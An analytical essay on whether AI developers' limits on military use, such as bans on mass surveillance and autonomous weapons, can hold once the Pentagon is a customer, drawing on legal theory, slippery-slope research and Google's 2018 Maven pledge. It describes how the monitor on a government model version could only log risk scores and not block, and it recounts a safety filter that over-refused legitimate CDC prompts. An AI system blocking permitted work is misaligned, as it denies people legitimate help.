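# Can AI companies' limits on military use stay stable once the military is a customer?

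## What a usage red line is, and how a rule differs from a standard

A usage red line is a use of a company's product that the company says it will not allow, whoever the customer is and whatever the benefit. Several developers of large AI models have drawn such lines around military and intelligence work. The two that come up most often are mass domestic surveillance, in which a government uses AI to watch its own population in bulk, and fully autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without a person making the decision. The same developers sell to armed forces. Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, OpenAI and xAI all have contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025.

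An AI company that limits military use while selling to the military has promised the public, and usually its own staff, that it won't allow some uses. It has also promised its customer a working product. Sooner or later the customer will want something that nobody anticipated when the company wrote the limit. The company may then amend the text, grant an exception, reinterpret a word, or quietly ignore a breach. Any of these weakens the limit, a process generally called erosion. Many people intuitively expect flat prohibitions to resist erosion better than limits that require case-by-case judgment. Lawyers have argued over a version of that intuition since at least the nineteenth century, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

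The term "red line" describes how firmly a company commits to a limit, while "bright-line rule" describes how the limit is worded. Under a bright-line rule, whether the limit applies depends on a few plain facts specified in advance, which leaves little to judgement. A standard instead states an aim or a quality, such as "appropriate human oversight", and someone has to decide how it applies to each case. A company can firmly announce a red line and still word it as a standard.

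### Where a company can write a limit

The most visible place for a red line is a public statement of principles, such as a charter, a blog post or an essay by the chief executive. Anyone can read it, and anyone who kept a copy can tell when the text changes. But no outsider has signed it, so the company's leadership can rewrite it at any time. Google reversed its published ban on surveillance and weapons work in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Readers also can't see what customers do, so they learn of a breach only if a soldier, an employee or a journalist tells them.

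A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a company's models. The company writes it and can usually revise it alone. It can also look for violations on its own commercial servers, because the requests pass through its systems. Government customers may get different terms. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a lawsuit over the government's attempt to exclude Anthropic from federal and defence work, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts about the Pentagon's use of Claude. By January 2026, the policy covering that use had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed for offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but had prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" throughout.

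When the customer agrees to such terms in a contract, neither side can change them alone, so they are more durable than terms in a blog post, at least until renewal. But a contract doesn't make it easier to see whether the terms are being followed. The court described the military limit on Claude as "purely contractual": Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon itself was best placed to notice if it broke the limit. The public sees even less. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get the four companies' contracts, and the government blacked out much of what it handed over.

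A company can also build a limit into the model's safety stack, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make a deployed model refuse or report some requests. The limit then applies whether or not the user has read any policy. The company can change it by training a new version or loosening a filter, and a customer can bargain for such a change. Outsiders have no text to compare over time. How much the company can see depends on the version of the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, safeguards on commercial Claude detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had only a limited monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the monitor could not block anything.

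Technical limits can also block legitimate uses. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The filter was not meant to exclude disease researchers, but it had no information about who was sending the prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the agency a version that suited its mission.

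Deployment architecture is the arrangement of machines and networks on which the model runs. The company and the customer settle it, often with a cloud provider in between, and changing it later means moving equipment and changing permissions. Sometimes the architecture itself acts as the limit, since a company that never supplies a version able to run on board a drone has less need to rely on a promise about drones. More often it determines who would see a breach of a limit written elsewhere, because the company holds the logs when the model runs on its own cloud and the military holds them when a copy runs on a classified network.

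The last place to set a red line is in a statute. Only a legislature can change it, and it binds the armed forces whichever company supplies the model. Courts, inspectors general and legislative committees can demand evidence that a software vendor could not, although secrecy slows them too. But statutes can be out of date. In its talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If that is right, a company that promises only to keep its customers within the law does nothing to fill the law's gaps. The Pentagon's preferred contract term, the "any lawful use" clause, would let it use a model for anything the law permits, leaving statute as the only limit.

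A company can write the same prohibition in several of these places, and the versions may differ. A ban in its public principles does little to restrict use on a classified network if the contract for that network omits it.

### The July 2025 contracts

A company faces a different kind of pressure once it has a military customer relationship, meaning an ongoing contract under which armed forces or their contractors depend on its product and it depends on their business. The four best-documented examples began on July 14, 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI of up to $200 million each, with no guarantee of the full sum. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps with little supervision, for a range of military missions. Anthropic's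 agreement was to run for two years.

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of paperwork that describe a closer relationship than a software sale. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans, brief officials on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and join tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. They also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called a conflict of interest.

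Later amendments to the contracts added deliverables, and the government redacted their descriptions. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began while they were negotiating such an amendment, which would have put Claude on classified networks.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge research fellow who studies machine learning in war, told the outlet that this degree of integration "casts some doubt on the supposed contractual limits". Her statement goes further than the documents, which record cooperation but contain no example of a company allowing a prohibited use. They do show that the terms were never permanently settled. The customer could reopen them with each new deliverable and each new network, when the company already had engineers on the project and expected revenue from it.

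The dependence goes beyond money. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the Top Secret facility clearance that lets it support classified work, and defence contractors have built Claude into their own products. A supplier that leaves loses that investment, and its customers have to rebuild those products. The Pentagon had deliberately signed four suppliers at once, which made any one of them easier to replace.

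### What a rule does

Legal writers measure how rule-like a limit is by asking what an official must do to apply it. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, took this idea from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Ihering and called it "formal realizability". At one extreme are rules, where the official checks for a list of easily recognised facts and, if all are present, responds in a fixed way. For example, a clerk applies the legal age of majority by looking at a date of birth. At the other extreme are standards such as good faith, due care and reasonableness. Each names one of the law's aims directly, so a judge must find out what happened and then assess it against that aim. Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, used the same distinction to study the US Supreme Court.

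Kennedy, who was collecting existing arguments on both sides, credits rules with two virtues. They give people enough certainty to plan, and they restrain officials from deciding on improper grounds, from political bias to corruption. At an AI company, the official is whoever decides whether a general's request fits the policy, and the improper ground is how much the military pays. A rule that depends on plain facts gives that person less room to conclude, in good faith or otherwise, that the policy allows the request.

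A drawback of rules is that they fit their purpose badly in some cases. Suppose the law denies legal capacity to people under 21 because immature people cannot choose freely. The rule is over-inclusive because it bars mature 19-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets through immature 30-year-olds. A ban on weapons that fire without human approval has both faults. It would stop a warship's automatic gun from shooting down an incoming missile when the crew has two seconds to react, and it would allow an inattentive officer to approve every target that appears on a screen.

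In practice, a rule differs from a standard only when following the rule conflicts with its purpose. If a company waives its rule whenever the two seem to conflict, it is really applying the purpose, and it has a standard worded as a rule. A company that wants a rule therefore has to accept some results that look foolish at the time. That is easy to agree to when discussing policy, but much harder when a customer has a good reason for an exception.

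Adding exceptions to a rule one by one can prevent foolish results, but Kennedy points out that it also creates uncertainty about which provision applies. If the law sets separate ages for voting, drinking, driving, marrying and making contracts, each age may be perfectly clear, yet officials have to decide which one governs a borderline case. A prohibition on surveillance with separate exceptions for foreign intelligence, training exercises and protecting bases would have the same problem, because the boundaries between the exceptions would be unclear even if each exception were a bright line.

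### What each form costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, recast the choice as a question of when to spend effort. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody must work out its content before any case has arisen. A standard tends to cost more to use, because people must work out what it requires each time they act, and an adjudicator must do so again when judging what they did. In the simplest notation, let $F$ be the cost of writing the limit, $a$ the cost of applying it to one case, and $n$ the number of cases, with subscripts $R$ for the rule and $S$ for the standard:

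$$\text{rule} = F_R + n\,a_R \qquad\qquad \text{standard} = F_S + n\,a_S$$

Since $F_R$ is larger than $F_S$ and $a_S$ is larger than $a_R$, the rule becomes the cheaper of the two once

$$n > \frac{F_R - F_S}{a_S - a_R}.$$

Suppose a company needs 300 hours of lawyers' and engineers' time to write a detailed rule on targeting, but only 20 to write the standard "appropriate human oversight". If judging a request takes one hour under the rule and eight under the standard, the rule saves seven hours per request and makes up for its 280 extra hours of drafting after 40 requests. For 10 requests, the rule takes 310 hours in total and the standard takes 100. For 200 requests, the rule takes 500 hours and the standard takes 1,620.

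The comparison should also count the harm from mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the rule's bad fit does harm worth five hours per request on average, while errors of judgement under the standard do harm worth one. The total per request is then six hours under the rule and nine under the standard, and the break-even point rises to about 93 requests. If the rule's errors did harm worth eight hours or more per request, it would never break even. Rules therefore suit frequent and similar cases, while standards suit rare or varied ones. Military work includes both kinds. A query about whether an analyst may summarise intercepted messages could arise a thousand times a day, and a request to put a model in charge of a new kind of weapon perhaps once in a decade.

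Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted. In court, a judge eventually decides what the standard means, but no outsider does this on a classified network that the company cannot see into, so "appropriate" ends up meaning whatever the user took it to mean.

### The case for standards

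Standards also have advantages, some of which bear directly on powerful customers. Kennedy notes that clear rules let the proverbial "bad man" "walk the line" by studying the wording and doing harm just outside it. A customer with a large legal department is well equipped to do this. If a company forbids the use of its model to "fire" a weapon, the customer can have the model select the target, choose the moment and draft the order, then have a sergeant press the button. A standard that bans contributing to killing without real human judgement would cover all of that. A vague standard can also deter, because someone unsure where the limit is may stay well away from it.

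Another reason to choose a standard is that AI changes every few months in ways no one can foresee. Anyone who writes a detailed rule about it will get much of it wrong, both banning uses that should be allowed and allowing uses that should be banned. A standard doesn't need redrafting as the facts change, because its aim stays the same. The company can also learn as it applies the standard, starting with a broad aim and making it more specific through its decisions. Kennedy describes courts doing this, with each ruling adding a narrow rule tied to the facts of the case.

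Some writers hold that it is a moral failure to refuse to look at the particular case. *Crystals and Mud in Property Law*, a chapter of *Property and Persuasion* (Rose, 1994), recounts a dispute between two American legal scholars. Frank Easterbrook wanted judges to decide with future planners in mind, so that people would learn to protect themselves in advance. Laurence Tribe replied that judges also tell a society what kind of society it is, and that permitting gross unfairness for the sake of clear rules corrodes its moral understanding of itself. An officer who believes that a forbidden use would save a hundred hostages has a serious argument of the same kind as Tribe's.

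Kennedy lists replies that defenders of rules can make. A standard's vague threat deters good conduct along with bad. It may also be a "paper tiger", because a harsh penalty that might never come can deter less than a mild one that is certain. A clear rule also lets possible victims know where they are unprotected. Buyers who know that the law will not rescue them inspect the house. Similarly, citizens and legislators who know that a company's ban does not cover some use can look for protection elsewhere, while a vague assurance may leave them thinking they are already protected.

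The second of these replies seems the strongest when the customer is an army. Uncertainty deters only people who fear the penalty. A supplier's main penalty is cutting off service, which is drastic, expensive, and hard to justify over an ambiguous breach that it probably never saw. Breaches of a rule can also be hard for the supplier to see, but if the rule is based on plain facts, a clerk, an auditor or a disgruntled contractor can recognise a breach without knowing what the company would have thought appropriate.

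Discretion also invites lobbying. One of the arguments for clear rules that Rose surveys is that the freer a decision-maker is to change its mind, the more effort interested parties will put into changing it. A company that says it decides case by case gives its largest customer reason to think that pressure may work.

### Why clear rules blur

Rose found that clear rules in property law often do not stay clear, even where the stakes are high, which suggests that clarity has drawbacks as well as advantages. The law moved back and forth between hard-edged rules, which she calls crystals, and vague ones, which she calls mud. Economists had argued instead that people define their rights more sharply as a resource becomes scarcer and more valuable.

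Mortgages are her clearest example. In early English law the borrower handed over title to the land and got it back by repaying on a fixed day. If he missed the day he lost the land, whatever his excuse. The rule was clear, but a lender could exploit it by making himself hard to find when the money was due. From the seventeenth century the courts of equity, which could soften the strict law, gave borrowers more and more time, until nobody could say exactly when a borrower had lost the land for good. Lenders tried to restore a clear rule through their contracts. They asked borrowers to sign away the right to extra time, but in 1878 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce such waivers. They also recast the loan as a sale by instalments, in which the buyer got title only after the last payment. California's courts enforced those contracts strictly in the 1890s. By the 1960s they were treating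 them as disguised mortgages, after a series of cases that ended with one about an elderly woman who had stopped paying because she wrongly believed she was being cheated.

Public land registers also shifted from a rule toward a standard. Legislatures created them so that the written record alone would determine ownership. Judges then faced buyers who forgot to register, clerks who misplaced deeds, and dealers who registered first despite knowing that the land had already been sold to someone else. In most American states, a buyer who knew or should have known of an earlier sale now loses, whatever the register contains. Under this standard, one court held that a buyer should have asked where the manure on a field came from.

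A clear rule tends to come under pressure when it would ruin a sympathetic person or reward a scoundrel. Rose doubts that anyone can choose permanently between clear rules and vague standards, which she calls crystals and mud. This suggests that a company's clear prohibition will be in most danger when the first really deserving exception arises, and that a limit that has become vague may be redrawn sharply after a scandal. Researchers have also used theory and experiments to study how one exception makes the next more likely.

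The parallel with mortgage law is imperfect, because the judges who muddied that law were protecting weak parties against strong ones. When a defence ministry asks an AI company for flexibility, the ministry is the stronger party, and no court decides whether the hardship is real. Another argument in Rose's chapter, which she takes from the property scholar Thomas Merrill, also favours crystals here. Merrill observed that the law tends to use hard-edged rules where the parties can easily find each other and strike a deal. Anyone who wants to cross a field, for example, can ask the owner, and a strict rule against trespass makes them ask. A company and the Pentagon are already dealing with each other directly, so a strict prohibition would oblige the Pentagon to ask openly for a change, and the company to answer.

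### A clause that looks like a rule

A hypothetical contract term reads, "The Customer shall not permit the Model to engage a human target without meaningful human control." It is worded as a prohibition with no exceptions, and a company could truthfully call it a red line in public.

Suppose the model ranks forty people as probable combatants, and an officer approves the whole list in two minutes. One lawyer will call that meaningful control because the officer could have struck off any name. Another will object that three seconds a name is barely enough time to read it. Both readings fit the clause because "meaningful" is a standard, and applying it requires a judgment about the purpose of the limit.

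To turn the clause into a rule, a drafter would have to replace the word with specific facts. The rule might forbid a strike on a person unless a named officer has opened that person's file and entered an approval within the previous hour. A clerk could check compliance from the log. But the rule would have the usual faults of rules. It would forbid a strike that an officer approved 61 minutes earlier after a day of careful study, and allow one that an officer approved within the hour after only glancing at the file.

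The difference between a rule and a standard is one of degree, and it can shift. Kennedy observes that lawyers disagree about which words are factual enough to form a rule, and that their answers change over time. In antitrust law, some have thought that "competition" yields precise answers, while others have thought it only a standard. "Domestic", "surveillance" and "autonomous" are open to the same dispute. As a rough test, a clause is a rule if two people who disagree about the merits of a use could still agree on whether the clause covers it.

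### Six questions for every case

Wording is only one factor that might decide whether a limit lasts. To compare a weapons clause with, say, a rule about embryos, we have to ask the same questions about both.

1. How was the limit worded? The answer places it somewhere between a bright-line rule and a standard, whatever its authors called it.
2. Where was it written? It may have been in public principles, a usage policy, a contract, the safety stack, the deployment architecture or a statute, or in several of these in different words.
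3. Who could change it, and did they need anyone else's consent?
4. Who could see a breach? Someone who can see one may still have no power to stop it.
5. What did refusing cost? The cost may be a lost contract, lost staff or customers, or a penalty from the government.
6. What happened? The limit may have held, or given way by amendment, exception, reinterpretation or non-enforcement, and in some cases the evidence is too thin to tell.

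## How small exceptions grow: mechanisms and experiments

*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the probability that other people will make decision B, which you oppose. The usual objection to slippery-slope arguments is that a company could grant one good exception and refuse a later bad one, because managers who can tell the difference today should be able to do so next year. Volokh replied that this assumes the same people will make both decisions. Even if there is a sensible place to draw a line between A and B, other people may draw it so as to allow B too. At an AI company, they could be a new chief executive, a sales team, or the general who takes over from the one who agreed the terms.

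Volokh gives an example from Princeton, New Jersey. In 1993 a local health official, whose commission was trying to keep minors away from cigarette machines, said there was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in restaurants, taverns and similar places. Like most real examples, this one doesn't prove that the first measure led to the second, since opinion about smoking was changing anyway.

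In an earlier article, *Slippery Slopes* (1985), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that people exaggerate many such claims. A slippery-slope argument depends on a prediction that the first step will make the bad one more likely, and the mere possibility of the bad step is not evidence for that prediction. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, illustrates the point with the US government's power to tax. The government could in theory tax all income at 100%, but it has no incentive to wreck the economy, so an ordinary income tax does not make a 100% tax more likely. A military customer often has an incentive to take the next step, because a model it has already cleared for one mission may be useful for several others.

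### Five ways down

Volokh wrote about voters, legislators and judges, and did not look closely at executive decisions. His five main mechanisms still apply fairly easily to a company, where the people whose support can shift are executives, employees and investors.

The simplest mechanism is what he calls a cost-lowering slope, in which one step can make the next one cheaper. Suppose a city is considering police cameras on its street lamps. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or a permanent archive, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of each group that wants cameras would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for the full system gets 70% of the 60%, or 42%, and fails. A proposal for plain cameras gets that 42% plus 70% of the middle 20%, which makes 56%, and passes. A few years later, with the cameras already up, the extra features cost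 almost nothing, and all of the 60% vote for them. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but by voting for plain cameras, the people who wanted only those have helped bring about the result they most dislike. A first step can also provide information, experience or legal powers that make later steps easier. For example, a supplier that connects its model to a classified network to plan deliveries has already done much of the work needed to use it there to pick targets.

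People may also treat the fact that something is allowed as evidence that it is right. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about peyote may reasonably infer that it is dangerous because Congress banned it, probably after consulting experts. Volokh expects such attitude-altering slopes where few people have strong views, people trust the institution that decided, and the subject seems to need expertise. People may also infer a broader principle than the decision-makers had in mind. If cameras photograph drivers who run red lights, people could conclude that the police may photograph people in the act of breaking the law, or that they may record anything that happens in public. Once everyone has forgotten the original debate, advocates of the next measure can cite the broader principle. At a supplier, engineers who have spent a year helping an agency summarise foreigners' messages may come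 to see this as ordinary work and not object when some of the senders are citizens.

Some advocates count on this effect. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured a total gun ban. Krauthammer called a ban on assault weapons "purely symbolic" and defended it as a way to get the public used to regulation before stricter measures came.

Small changes can also get through because nobody thinks they are worth opposing. Most people have time for only a few big questions, so they leave the small ones to experts or to whoever cares most. They also don't want to look petty or extreme by objecting. Volokh calls this small-change tolerance. A customer might ask a supplier to let its model rank ships by military importance, then vehicles, then buildings, then the people inside them, and each request would seem too small to dispute.

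Volokh finds the same pattern in courts. When a rule's boundary is vague, a judge can place it anywhere within a range that most observers find reasonable. The next judge starts from that boundary, so the range of reasonable choices shifts. Judges also like to present their decisions as fully consistent with precedent, so they may say, and believe, that the rule was always this broad. A company official who repeatedly interprets "appropriate human oversight" is in much the same position.

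The fourth mechanism, political power, changes the relative size of the groups with a stake in a decision. Suppose half the voters own handguns and oppose banning them by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour a ban by 75% to 25%. The ban has 47.5% support and fails. The legislature then requires an expensive safety course, which puts off new buyers until only 40% of voters own handguns. Support for a ban rises to 53%, although opinion within each group has not changed. Similarly, a supplier's defence work may grow from a pilot project with six engineers into a division of several hundred people, who have good reason to argue against any limit that threatens the next contract.

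Political momentum depends on how strong a side appears to be. Legislators can only guess how much a lobby could hurt them, so they look at whether it has been winning. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, its supporters took the vote as proof that the National Rifle Association could be beaten, and expected further laws to follow. If a supplier drops one restriction after a public dispute with a defence ministry, the ministry may conclude that the supplier will drop the others too, and rival suppliers may see no point in keeping theirs.

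The wording of a limit matters more for some of these mechanisms than for others. A bright-line rule doesn't raise the cost of a network connection or shrink a defence division. It should help more against gradual reinterpretation, because people can see when a request crosses the line. Volokh also suspects that attitudes shift more easily when a complex rule replaces a simple one, since people who find a question complicated tend to defer to authority. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh describes how a finely balanced position may collapse because it is too much work to apply. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the exception to free speech that lets governments ban obscenity, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to administer. This problem counts against both vague standards and rules with a dozen carefully drafted exceptions.

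### What can stop a slope

One remedy is to block B directly, which makes A safe. Volokh argues that a constitutional right to own guns could make modest gun controls easier to pass, because gun owners would no longer fear that registration leads to confiscation. Another remedy is to keep B expensive. For example, a city can buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. An AI supplier can leave out the connections that targeting would need, though a customer with enough money and time can add them later.

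If neither remedy is available, people may refuse A only because they fear B. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, because everyone loses a measure that most people wanted. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed the same problem mathematically in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In one of their examples, the elite of an absolute monarchy would gain from a constitutional monarchy, because a more secure middle class would invest more. But the constitution would give the middle class enough power to introduce democracy, and the elite would then lose its privileges. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy, even though both groups would be better off under the constitutional one.

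In an invented example, a strict limit is worth 5 a year to a supplier, counting both revenue and reputation. With one popular exception, the arrangement is worth 7 a year, and with no limit at all it is worth 2. If the exception gives the customer enough leverage to remove the limit a year later, then over three years the company gets 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 by agreeing and 15 by refusing. A manager who thinks only about this year compares 7 with 5 and agrees. Refusing is better only if the exception would lead to the limit's removal. If it would have stayed a single exception, the company loses 2 a year by refusing.

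Refusing the first step also requires a position one can hold. In most negotiations each side would rather concede a little more than fail to agree, and each knows this about the other, so almost any position could give way. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that people settle at a focal point, where each expects the other not to expect a further retreat. Someone who has demanded 60% can fall back to 50% and stop there, but someone who falls back to 49% seems likely to keep conceding. Troops who retreat to a river can make a stand there for a similar reason. The stopping point may have little to recommend it except that there is no other obvious place to stop.

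Schelling applied this to the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War. An agreement to allow "some gas" would have left open how much, where and in what circumstances. The armies might have allowed gas only against military targets, only by defending forces or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer or more sensible than a complete ban. But each side would have had to guess which limit the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended all restraint. Both sides could understand "no gas" without guessing. Schelling concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, since a difference of degree gives the parties no obvious place to stop.

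Schelling made the same argument about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he asked, "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Once an army may use a nuclear weapon on a uniquely important bridge, he argued, it will easily find a second target almost as important. He also thought that not using nuclear weapons in Korea had made them harder to use afterwards. If the US government had wanted to be free to use them in later wars, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need. By the same reasoning, a military customer may press hard for an exception it barely needs, because the exception would end the expectation that the supplier always refuses.

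"No military use" is a fairly good focal point for an AI company, while "responsible military use" is a poor one. "No fully autonomous weapons" falls somewhere in between, because autonomy is a matter of degree.

The analogy with war is weak in one respect, because a supplier can't retaliate in kind against a general who breaks its terms. Each army refrained from using gas partly because the other could use it in return. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited gas, but in Schelling's view it only supplied terms that both sides could keep if they chose. A focal point may therefore be more useful to a supplier for coordinating other people, such as employees who might resign together over a broken promise. Schelling observed that people in a leaderless revolt need a signal so clear that each can be sure the others have understood it the same way. Employees need a similar signal, and a plain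 prohibition is a better one than an argument about whether oversight was appropriate.

Some writers use "Schelling fence" for a focal point that someone chooses in advance and commits to defending, even against their own later judgement. Commitment is important because each step can change the standards of the person who decides on the next one. Suppose a company replaces its policy team every year, and each new team is comfortable with limits 5% weaker than those it inherited. The founders would not have accepted more than 5% in total. After ten years the limits have about 60% of their original strength ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and no team has done anything it thought was wrong. To prevent this, the founders could pick a conspicuous line at the start and make it hard to cross, for example by giving an outside body a veto over changes.

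### Laboratory evidence

These arguments show how small exceptions could lead to larger ones, but not how often they do. Psychologists have tested part of the question with students and other volunteers, mostly by giving them chances to cheat.

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four laboratory studies in which participants had the job of catching other people's cheating. They were less likely to criticise behaviour that got worse gradually than behaviour that got worse abruptly. If this carries over to companies, then journalists and employees will notice when a supplier deletes a prohibition, but may miss the same change made in six small revisions.

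It would be unwise to rely heavily on these four studies. Harvard University found that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report on the origin of their data, has a page for this paper with a question about whether she was involved in collecting the data. That doesn't show that anything is wrong with the studies.

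In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), Welsh and colleagues expected that people would excuse each small offence to themselves, a process called moral disengagement, and so become ready for a slightly larger one. Participants threw away their papers before leaving, so they had reason to think nobody could check their work. But the researchers could match worksheets to answers afterwards using coded numbers on both, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. People whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions.

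Big Think quotes researchers on what appears to be the same work, with more detailed figures. When the stakes rose gradually, 50% of participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% did so. Since half of the gradual group cheated at the lowest stake, having started seems to have mattered more than the slow rise in the stakes. The gradual group also had two earlier rounds in which to learn that nobody seemed to be checking, as a customer may learn after breaking a supplier's terms on a classified network.

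Köbis and three colleagues (2017) found the opposite pattern in four experiments on bribery. People were more likely to engage in severe bribery when they could go straight to it than when they had begun with something minor. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, and differences in how people judged the acts did not explain the result. Pacific Standard's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes the first experiment, in which 86 university students played the chief executive of a construction company in a five-round auction. One group could first invite a public official to a banquet, which gave them an advantage in the bidding, and later offer a private holiday, which gave them a larger one. The other group could offer the holiday straight away.

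Köbis and colleagues suspected that a large bribe might look like a rare chance to gain a lot from a single act. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* presents this as an alternative to the usual account of gradual decline, in which people keep a good opinion of themselves by behaving only slightly worse each time.

The two sets of results can both be true, because the experiments had different designs and neither replicates or refutes the other. In the cheating experiment, people took small sums repeatedly and alone, and the comparison group had no chance to practise. In the bribery experiment, participants competed for a prize, and those who began with the banquet had a milder way to gain an advantage. Students playing for small rewards are also in a very different position from a company that has lawyers and shareholders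 and is dealing with a defence ministry. Still, the bribery results suggest that a supplier might turn down small requests for years and then give up its whole policy for one very large contract, a danger the slope metaphor leaves out.

### How many times a limit must hold

A rough calculation shows why the number of decisions matters. Suppose a supplier applies a standard to each sensitive request, and every request has a 5% chance of winning a concession. If 50 requests arrive over three years, the chance that none of them succeeds is

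$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

A second supplier has a flat rule and turns down all such requests without discussion. It reopens the rule once a year, and each time there is a 20% chance that it abandons it. The chance that the rule survives three years is

$$0.80^{3} \approx 0.51.$$

A supplier is four times as likely to give way at an annual review as at a single request. But the second supplier is still more than six times as likely as the first to get through the three years without giving way, because it faces only three reviews.

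The rule loses its advantage if the customer can reopen it more often. With a review every quarter and the same 20% risk each time, the rule's chance of survival falls to about 7% ($0.80^{12}$). The advantage also disappears if the first supplier faces only 13 requests, or if it is disciplined enough to keep the risk from each of the 50 to about 1.3%. A rule that is renegotiated with every contract amendment may be no safer than a standard applied by a careful supplier.

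The comparison looks quite different if we count harmful uses. The first supplier makes 2.5 concessions on average. The second makes none until its rule falls. If the reviews take place at the start of each year, the requests arrive evenly, and the supplier grants every request once the rule is gone, it will allow about 17 of the 50 on average. On these figures, the first supplier's standard is the better choice unless the first concession causes most of the harm. That could be true of mass surveillance, where a single approved programme may cover the whole population, but it is less likely when each request concerns one small operation.

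These figures assume that the requests are independent, so they include no slippery slope. A simple way to add one is to assume that every concession raises the chance of conceding to each later request by three percentage points. The first supplier then makes about 5.6 concessions on average instead of 2.5. Its chance of making none is still 8%, because the slope begins only after the first concession.

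The annual risk to the flat rule may change too. Schelling thought nineteen years without nuclear war were part of why using the weapons had become such a grave decision. If each year of refusal strengthens the expectation of another, the risk might fall from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, and the rule would have about a 68% chance of surviving three years. But if the supplier's defence division grows and gains influence every year, as in Volokh's political power slope, the risk might rise from 20% to 30% and then to 40%, and the chance of survival would be about 34%.

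## Google: from a weapons pledge in 2018 to a classified contract in 2026

Google published its first limit on military uses of its AI in June 2018, as a list of things it would not build for any customer. By April 2026, Google had removed the list, and its closest equivalent was a sentence in a classified contract about what the Pentagon should not do with Google's models.

### Project Maven and the 2018 list

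The list came out of a staff revolt over Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help with targeting. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000. Google then said it would not renew the contract, and about a week later, on June 7, Pichai published the company's AI Principles.

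Under the heading "Applications we will not pursue", Google ruled out weapons with the "principal purpose or implementation" of causing or directly facilitating injury to people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but in the lawyers' vocabulary they were a mixture. The list was a red line because Google made no exception for a worthy customer or a large benefit, but applying "principal purpose" and "accepted norms" requires judgement. A missile's guidance software clearly has injury as its principal purpose, while a cloud database does not, even if a targeting officer consults it every day. Maven was close to the boundary, because software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is a reconnaissance tool, but officers may use what it finds to decide whom to strike. The employees who had just got Google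 out of Maven therefore could not be sure that the new principles would have prohibited the project.

Google's leadership could rewrite the principles without anyone's consent. Pichai did not say how anyone would hold the company to them, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. He said Google would keep working with the military "in many other areas", such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, as AFP reported in *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

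Still, the limit cost Google business. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, but Palantir took over the work, which has since grown to $13 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, credits the principles for that decision in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

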